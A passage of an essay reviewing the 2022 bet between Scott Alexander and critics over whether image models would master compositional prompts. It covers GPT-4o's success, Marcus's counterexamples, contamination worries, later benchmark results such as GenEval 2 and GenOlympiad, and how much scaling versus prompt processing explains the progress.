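Alexander also argued that pattern-matching and understanding are not fundamentally different. By his account, critics had said that AI could never get such prompts exactly right by matching patterns, because that took real understanding. GPT-4o then got them right, and he saw it as a better pattern-matcher than DALL-E 2 rather than a different kind of system. He said the same had happened with the simple arithmetic that GPT-2 failed. In his view, a model moves from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and people call it understanding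 once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. He granted that humans are still much better at some form of mental agency, but he considered this a large difference in degree.

The first half of this holds up fairly well. Vitor had called the problem AI-complete, and GPT-4o drew these scenes without being a general human-level intelligence. The pictures support the second half less well, because they don't show how the model made them. Someone who believes that composition takes real understanding could conclude from the raven with its key that GPT-4o has some. Alexander would probably be happy with that, but the two sides would then mostly be disagreeing about the word "understanding".

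### The prompt that GPT-4o failed

Alexander supplied a counterexample himself. He asked GPT-4o for a fox in lipstick with a red basketball under its arm, reading a newspaper whose headline announced that he had won the bet. He also asked for a raven on the fox's shoulder, holding a key in its mouth. The request combined parts of three of the bet's prompts, and GPT-4o didn't get it quite right. Alexander complained to a reader that the shoulder under the raven was almost an arm's length from the fox's neck.

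The failure bothered him because he thought a smart human could complete an arbitrarily complicated prompt. He thought the model was like a person who hears the prompt once and has to hold it in working memory. He compared this to mental arithmetic, where he thought models, like people, can often multiply two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones. He admitted that he couldn't prove his explanation and that the comparison with a listener was a bit awkward, since the model has access to the prompt the whole time.

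Some readers of Astral Codex Ten doubted that humans are so reliable, and one imagined giving an artist a 10,000-word prompt. Another replied that a person with an eraser and a few tries could probably place 50 objects correctly. The reply seems closer to the truth, but the person would do it by going back to the list and correcting mistakes, which Alexander thought the model couldn't do.

A reader raised a better objection. Image models at the time drew clock hands at about ten past ten whatever time the prompt gave, because most pictures of clocks look like that. A prompt for a clock at half past six gives the model almost nothing to keep track of, so working memory can't explain this failure. It looks more like the old problem of the astronaut in lipstick, where models drew the usual picture instead of the requested one.

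Alexander expected the problem to go away once models could plan by drawing part of a picture, checking the prompt and then drawing the rest. Later research gives this some support. *Think, Plan, Paint* (2026) describes ATLAS, a model that reasons about the layout before it draws. Its larger version scored about as well as Google's Nano Banana Pro on T2I-CompBench, a standard test of compositional prompts. But Alexander also wrote that developers might have to add planning "by hand", a partial concession to people who doubted that scaling would be enough.

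### Marcus's reply

Marcus did not dispute the bet itself, but he accused Alexander of making a motte-and-bailey argument by proving the modest claim that GPT-4o could draw the five scenes and then acting as if he had proved the much bolder claim that it had mastered composition. The accusation is slightly unfair, since the post included its own counterexample, but it's a reasonable complaint about the post's opening sentence.

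To show that GPT-4o had not mastered composition, Marcus asked it to draw a stage with five characters. From left to right, he wanted a one-armed person, a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear, a child who was carrying a donkey, and a doctor with a wheelless bicycle to carry. GPT-4o failed four times in a row. In the first picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads, and the bicycle had one wheel. GPT-4o also misread its own pictures when Marcus asked it to find the errors. He wrote that he needed less than an hour to find half a dozen clear failures like this.

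This rules out mastery in any ordinary sense, but it is weaker evidence that GPT-4o can't compose at all. The scene has about ten details, and a model that got each one right 80% of the time, independently, would fail four times in a row about 63% of the time. All the errors Marcus listed were also in the number of parts a thing had. He didn't report that GPT-4o gave the donkey to the doctor, which would be like putting the lipstick on the astronaut. His definition of composition includes the parts of a bear, so the example counts, but it mostly tests something the bet's prompts did not.

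Marcus's other argument was about data contamination, which happens when a model's training data includes test questions or material made for them. The five prompts had been public for three years. He thought generative AI could memorise anything, and that a developer could hire contractors to make training examples for any known problem without solving the general one. He said this was why he had thought the bet was stupid in 2022.

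### Whether GPT-4o had seen the answers

Alexander didn't think the bet was important enough for anyone to train a model specifically for it. He also argued in the comments that text about the bet couldn't help, because image models learn from pictures with captions. A reader answered that this might not be true of GPT-4o, which learns from text and images together and could have been trained on a comment explaining that the fox wears the lipstick. Alexander replied that the obstacle had always been the models' bias toward plausible pictures, not grammar, and that knowing what the sentence meant would not remove that bias.

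A new prompt was a more direct test. The same reader suggested a deep-sea diver holding a rabbit wearing eyeshadow, Alexander ran it on GPT-4o, and the reader found the result convincing. In *Open Thread 390*, Alexander cited this exchange as an example and wrote that it was "trivial to demonstrate" that GPT-4o succeeds on other prompts of about the same difficulty. Another reader spent an hour trying increasingly complex new prompts and reported that the vast majority worked.

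This is good evidence that GPT-4o hadn't just memorised five pictures. It doesn't rule out training on this type of prompt, because the diver prompt is the fox prompt with different nouns. A model trained on thousands of pictures of people holding animals in makeup would pass both. Probably nobody did this for a $100 bet, but researchers do something similar for established tests. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) reports building 50,000 training prompts for GenEval 2, a test of compositional prompts, while keeping the 800 official prompts out of training. This is a legitimate way to train a model, and it prevents copying, but a high score then partly reflects practice on similar prompts.

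Two other facts count against contamination as the main explanation. None of the earlier published tests had produced a correct raven picture, so GPT-4o had no known correct picture to copy for the hardest of the five prompts. Marcus also reported that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. This was a good independent check because Marcus is a sceptic and chose the prompt himself, although it was only one picture.

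Alexander thought his original post had already dealt with Marcus's remaining objections, since it admitted that harder prompts still failed. They agreed on that but disagreed about why. Alexander blamed a shortage of memory and planning, which he thought further progress would fix, while Marcus blamed "limitations inherent in LLMs", the large language models behind systems like ChatGPT.

### What Vitor thought was left

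Vitor's view was closer to Marcus's. He found the prompts a bit too easy and still considered composition one of the main struggles of current AI. He hadn't followed image models closely, so his new evidence came from language models. He wrote that they have trouble following many instructions at once, especially narrow ones that conflict.

As an example, Vitor described asking Anthropic's Claude to add a small feature to a script. Claude found the right places to edit and explained every change, but the script it returned was about half as long as the original and didn't run. Vitor considered this task much easier in principle than the programming Claude did well, since nearly all of the output should have been identical to the input. He expected developers to fix the problem, and asked whether the same kind of problem would then appear in other tasks where nobody had trained it away.

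The example is out of date, because coding models have improved a great deal since mid-2025. The question is fair, but it makes Vitor's position hard to test. If every solved case counts as a patch and every new failure as evidence of the underlying problem, no set of prompts could settle the matter. A more useful approach is to track how quickly models stop failing on many prompts of known difficulty.

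### Tests of later models

Image models now make almost no composition errors on simple prompts. GenEval, a test from 2023, has 553 prompts with one or two objects and a colour, a number or a position to get right. In *GenEval 2*, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) had three people judge each picture made from these prompts. Nano Banana, the image model that Google released in August 2025, got 96.7% right when a language model first rewrote the prompts in more detail. GenEval's automatic judge had scored the same pictures at only 82.1%.

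The judging was open to question, as it had been in the bet, because the automatic judge had not kept up with the models. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 227 pictures that the automatic judge had failed, and GPT-5.5 accepted 190 of them. So the 84% score that *Nucleus-Image* (2026) lists for GPT Image 1, the developer name for GPT-4o's image model, is probably too low.

GenEval 2 is harder, with 800 prompts that each combine three to ten details, as in "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". A picture counts as correct only if it gets every detail right. Human judges marked half of the test, divided among eight models. Nano Banana got 84% of the individual details right but only 31% of whole prompts, or 32% with rewritten prompts. Alibaba's Qwen-Image had the best result, 36% of whole prompts, also with rewriting. On the most complex prompts, the leading models scored close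 to zero.

These numbers make image models look worse at composition than they are. A model that got each detail right 84% of the time, independently, would get about 36% of these prompts completely right, so Nano Banana's failures are mostly what one would expect from occasional mistakes on individual details. On a prompt with five details, roughly the number in the bet's prompts, the same model would be right about 43% of the time and would almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries. The bet's pass rule was lenient enough that a model could easily meet it and still get most GenEval 2 prompts wrong.

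Models make more mistakes on some parts of composition than others, however. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time. Kamath and colleagues found that counting and verbs such as "chasing" were also hard. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) names counting and precise positioning as the weakest abilities of the best models. Vitor was therefore right about where the difficulty lies, though too pessimistic about how soon models would handle simple cases.

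*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) is a harder test for the newest models. Its 801 prompts set strict constraints, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass whose needle points toward the setting sun. Software marks the relevant objects in each picture and checks them against the prompt, and its answers matched human judges' 95% of the time. The strict score is the percentage of prompts for which the picture meets every constraint. The "counterfactual" prompts, which are the closest to those in the bet, describe things that go against common sense, like a football team celebrating because it lost.

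| System | Year | All prompts | Counterfactual | Spatial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 (GPT-4o) | 2025 | 5.2 | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Nano Banana | 2025 | 5.5 | 5.9 | 5.5 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 2025 | 23.9 | 27.8 | 11.2 |
| GPT-Image-2 (ChatGPT Images 2.0) | 2026 | 10.2 | 14.0 | 10.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 2026 | 14.9 | 23.0 | 18.4 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 2026 | 33.0 | 33.0 | 12.5 |
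| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 2026 | 40.5 | 38.4 | 26.7 |

The model that passed all five of the bet's prompts scores 5 out of 100 on this benchmark. Hu and colleagues chose prompts that leading models find hard, which partly explains the low scores, and many of the prompts test calculation or knowledge more than composition. The improvement since GPT-4o is more informative than the scores themselves. OpenAI's score has nearly tripled, and Google's best score is more than four times GPT-4o's.

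People have also rerun some of Marcus's older examples. In July 2025 an Astral Codex Ten reader gave ChatGPT slightly altered versions of two 2022 examples, a stack of coloured blocks and a horse riding a person, and it drew both. It made many errors on a newer example, a woman writing with her left hand while her watch shows 3:20. In April 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shared a ChatGPT Images 2.0 picture of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. Everything was in the right order, though the astronaut had strangely long toes and the model had added a road sign. This is only one picture that someone chose to post, but a horse riding an astronaut was Marcus's standard example of what these models couldn't draw.

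Marcus predicted in his reply that counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. With about a year to go, he looks likely to be right about image models, since the best of them fails three quarters of the GenOlympiad prompts. His explanation looks weaker. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, beat every image model on the test by writing a web page whose code draws the scene. Its pictures were less attractive, and Hu and colleagues attribute its score to the test's emphasis on reasoning. Still, the result suggests that much of the remaining trouble is in turning a correctly understood prompt into a picture. An Astral Codex Ten reader had suspected this in 2025, when Claude drew a watch showing 3:20 more or less correctly in code.

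### Whether scaling won the bet

Alexander predicted in 2022 that a bigger DALL-E of basically the same design would be enough. DALL-E 3 passed two of the five prompts, and the models that did better differed from DALL-E 2 in several ways.

| Model | How it takes in the prompt | How it makes the picture | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions | Diffusion | 0 |
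| Imagen (2022) | T5, a language model trained only on text | Diffusion | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Parti | A text encoder feeding an image-token generator | Autoregressive | 2, by Alexander's count |
| DALL-E 3 | ChatGPT rewrites the prompt first | Diffusion | 2 |
| Imagen 3 | A text encoder; training on detailed machine-written captions | Diffusion | 3 or 4 |
| GPT-4o | One model handles text and images | Autoregressive | 5 |

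A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually cleans it up into a picture. An autoregressive model produces a picture piece by piece, the way a language model produces words. The developer Max Woolf, whom Willison quotes, identified both GPT-4o's image model and Nano Banana as autoregressive. This design may well have helped GPT-4o succeed, but it wasn't sufficient, since Parti already had it in 2022 and did no better than DALL-E 3. It wasn't necessary either, since Imagen 3 met the bet's terms with diffusion.

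The way a model processes the prompt probably mattered more. OpenAI's paper on DALL-E 2 acknowledged that the model was worse at matching colours to objects than GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI model of about the same size. The researchers suspected that CLIP's summary of a prompt doesn't record which property belongs to which object. Google's paper on Imagen reported that scaling up the text encoder improved the pictures more than scaling up the part that generates the image.

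Captions also mattered, because a model can't learn where the lipstick goes from a caption that mentions only a fox. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI trained comparable models on ordinary captions and on detailed machine-written ones, and the models trained on detailed captions produced pictures that matched their prompts better.

Size alone seems to have helped less in comparisons between models of the same family. The largest version of Google's Parti, with 20 billion parameters, handled complex prompts better than the smaller versions. *Nucleus-Image* lists GenEval scores of 80% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Janus-Pro and 73% for the 1-billion-parameter version. On GenOlympiad, the 4-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of FLUX.2 klein both scored 2.9, though the test is so hard for small models that it might hide a real difference. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4o, so nobody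 outside the company can work out how much of its success came from size.

The cleanest comparison changes only the prompt and keeps the image model fixed. On GenEval 2, having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts raised FLUX.1's score from 15% to 30%. On GenOlympiad, rewriting by GPT-5.6 Sol more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's score, a bigger gain than OpenAI got by moving from GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2.5. Most of that gain came on prompts where the language model could do a calculation or compose a text in advance, and the strict score on spatial prompts fell. Even so, these results favor Alexander's first guess in 2022, that a slightly better language model would solve most of the problem, over his later claim that scale was all it took. The two explanations overlap, though, since scaling is a large part of how language models got better.
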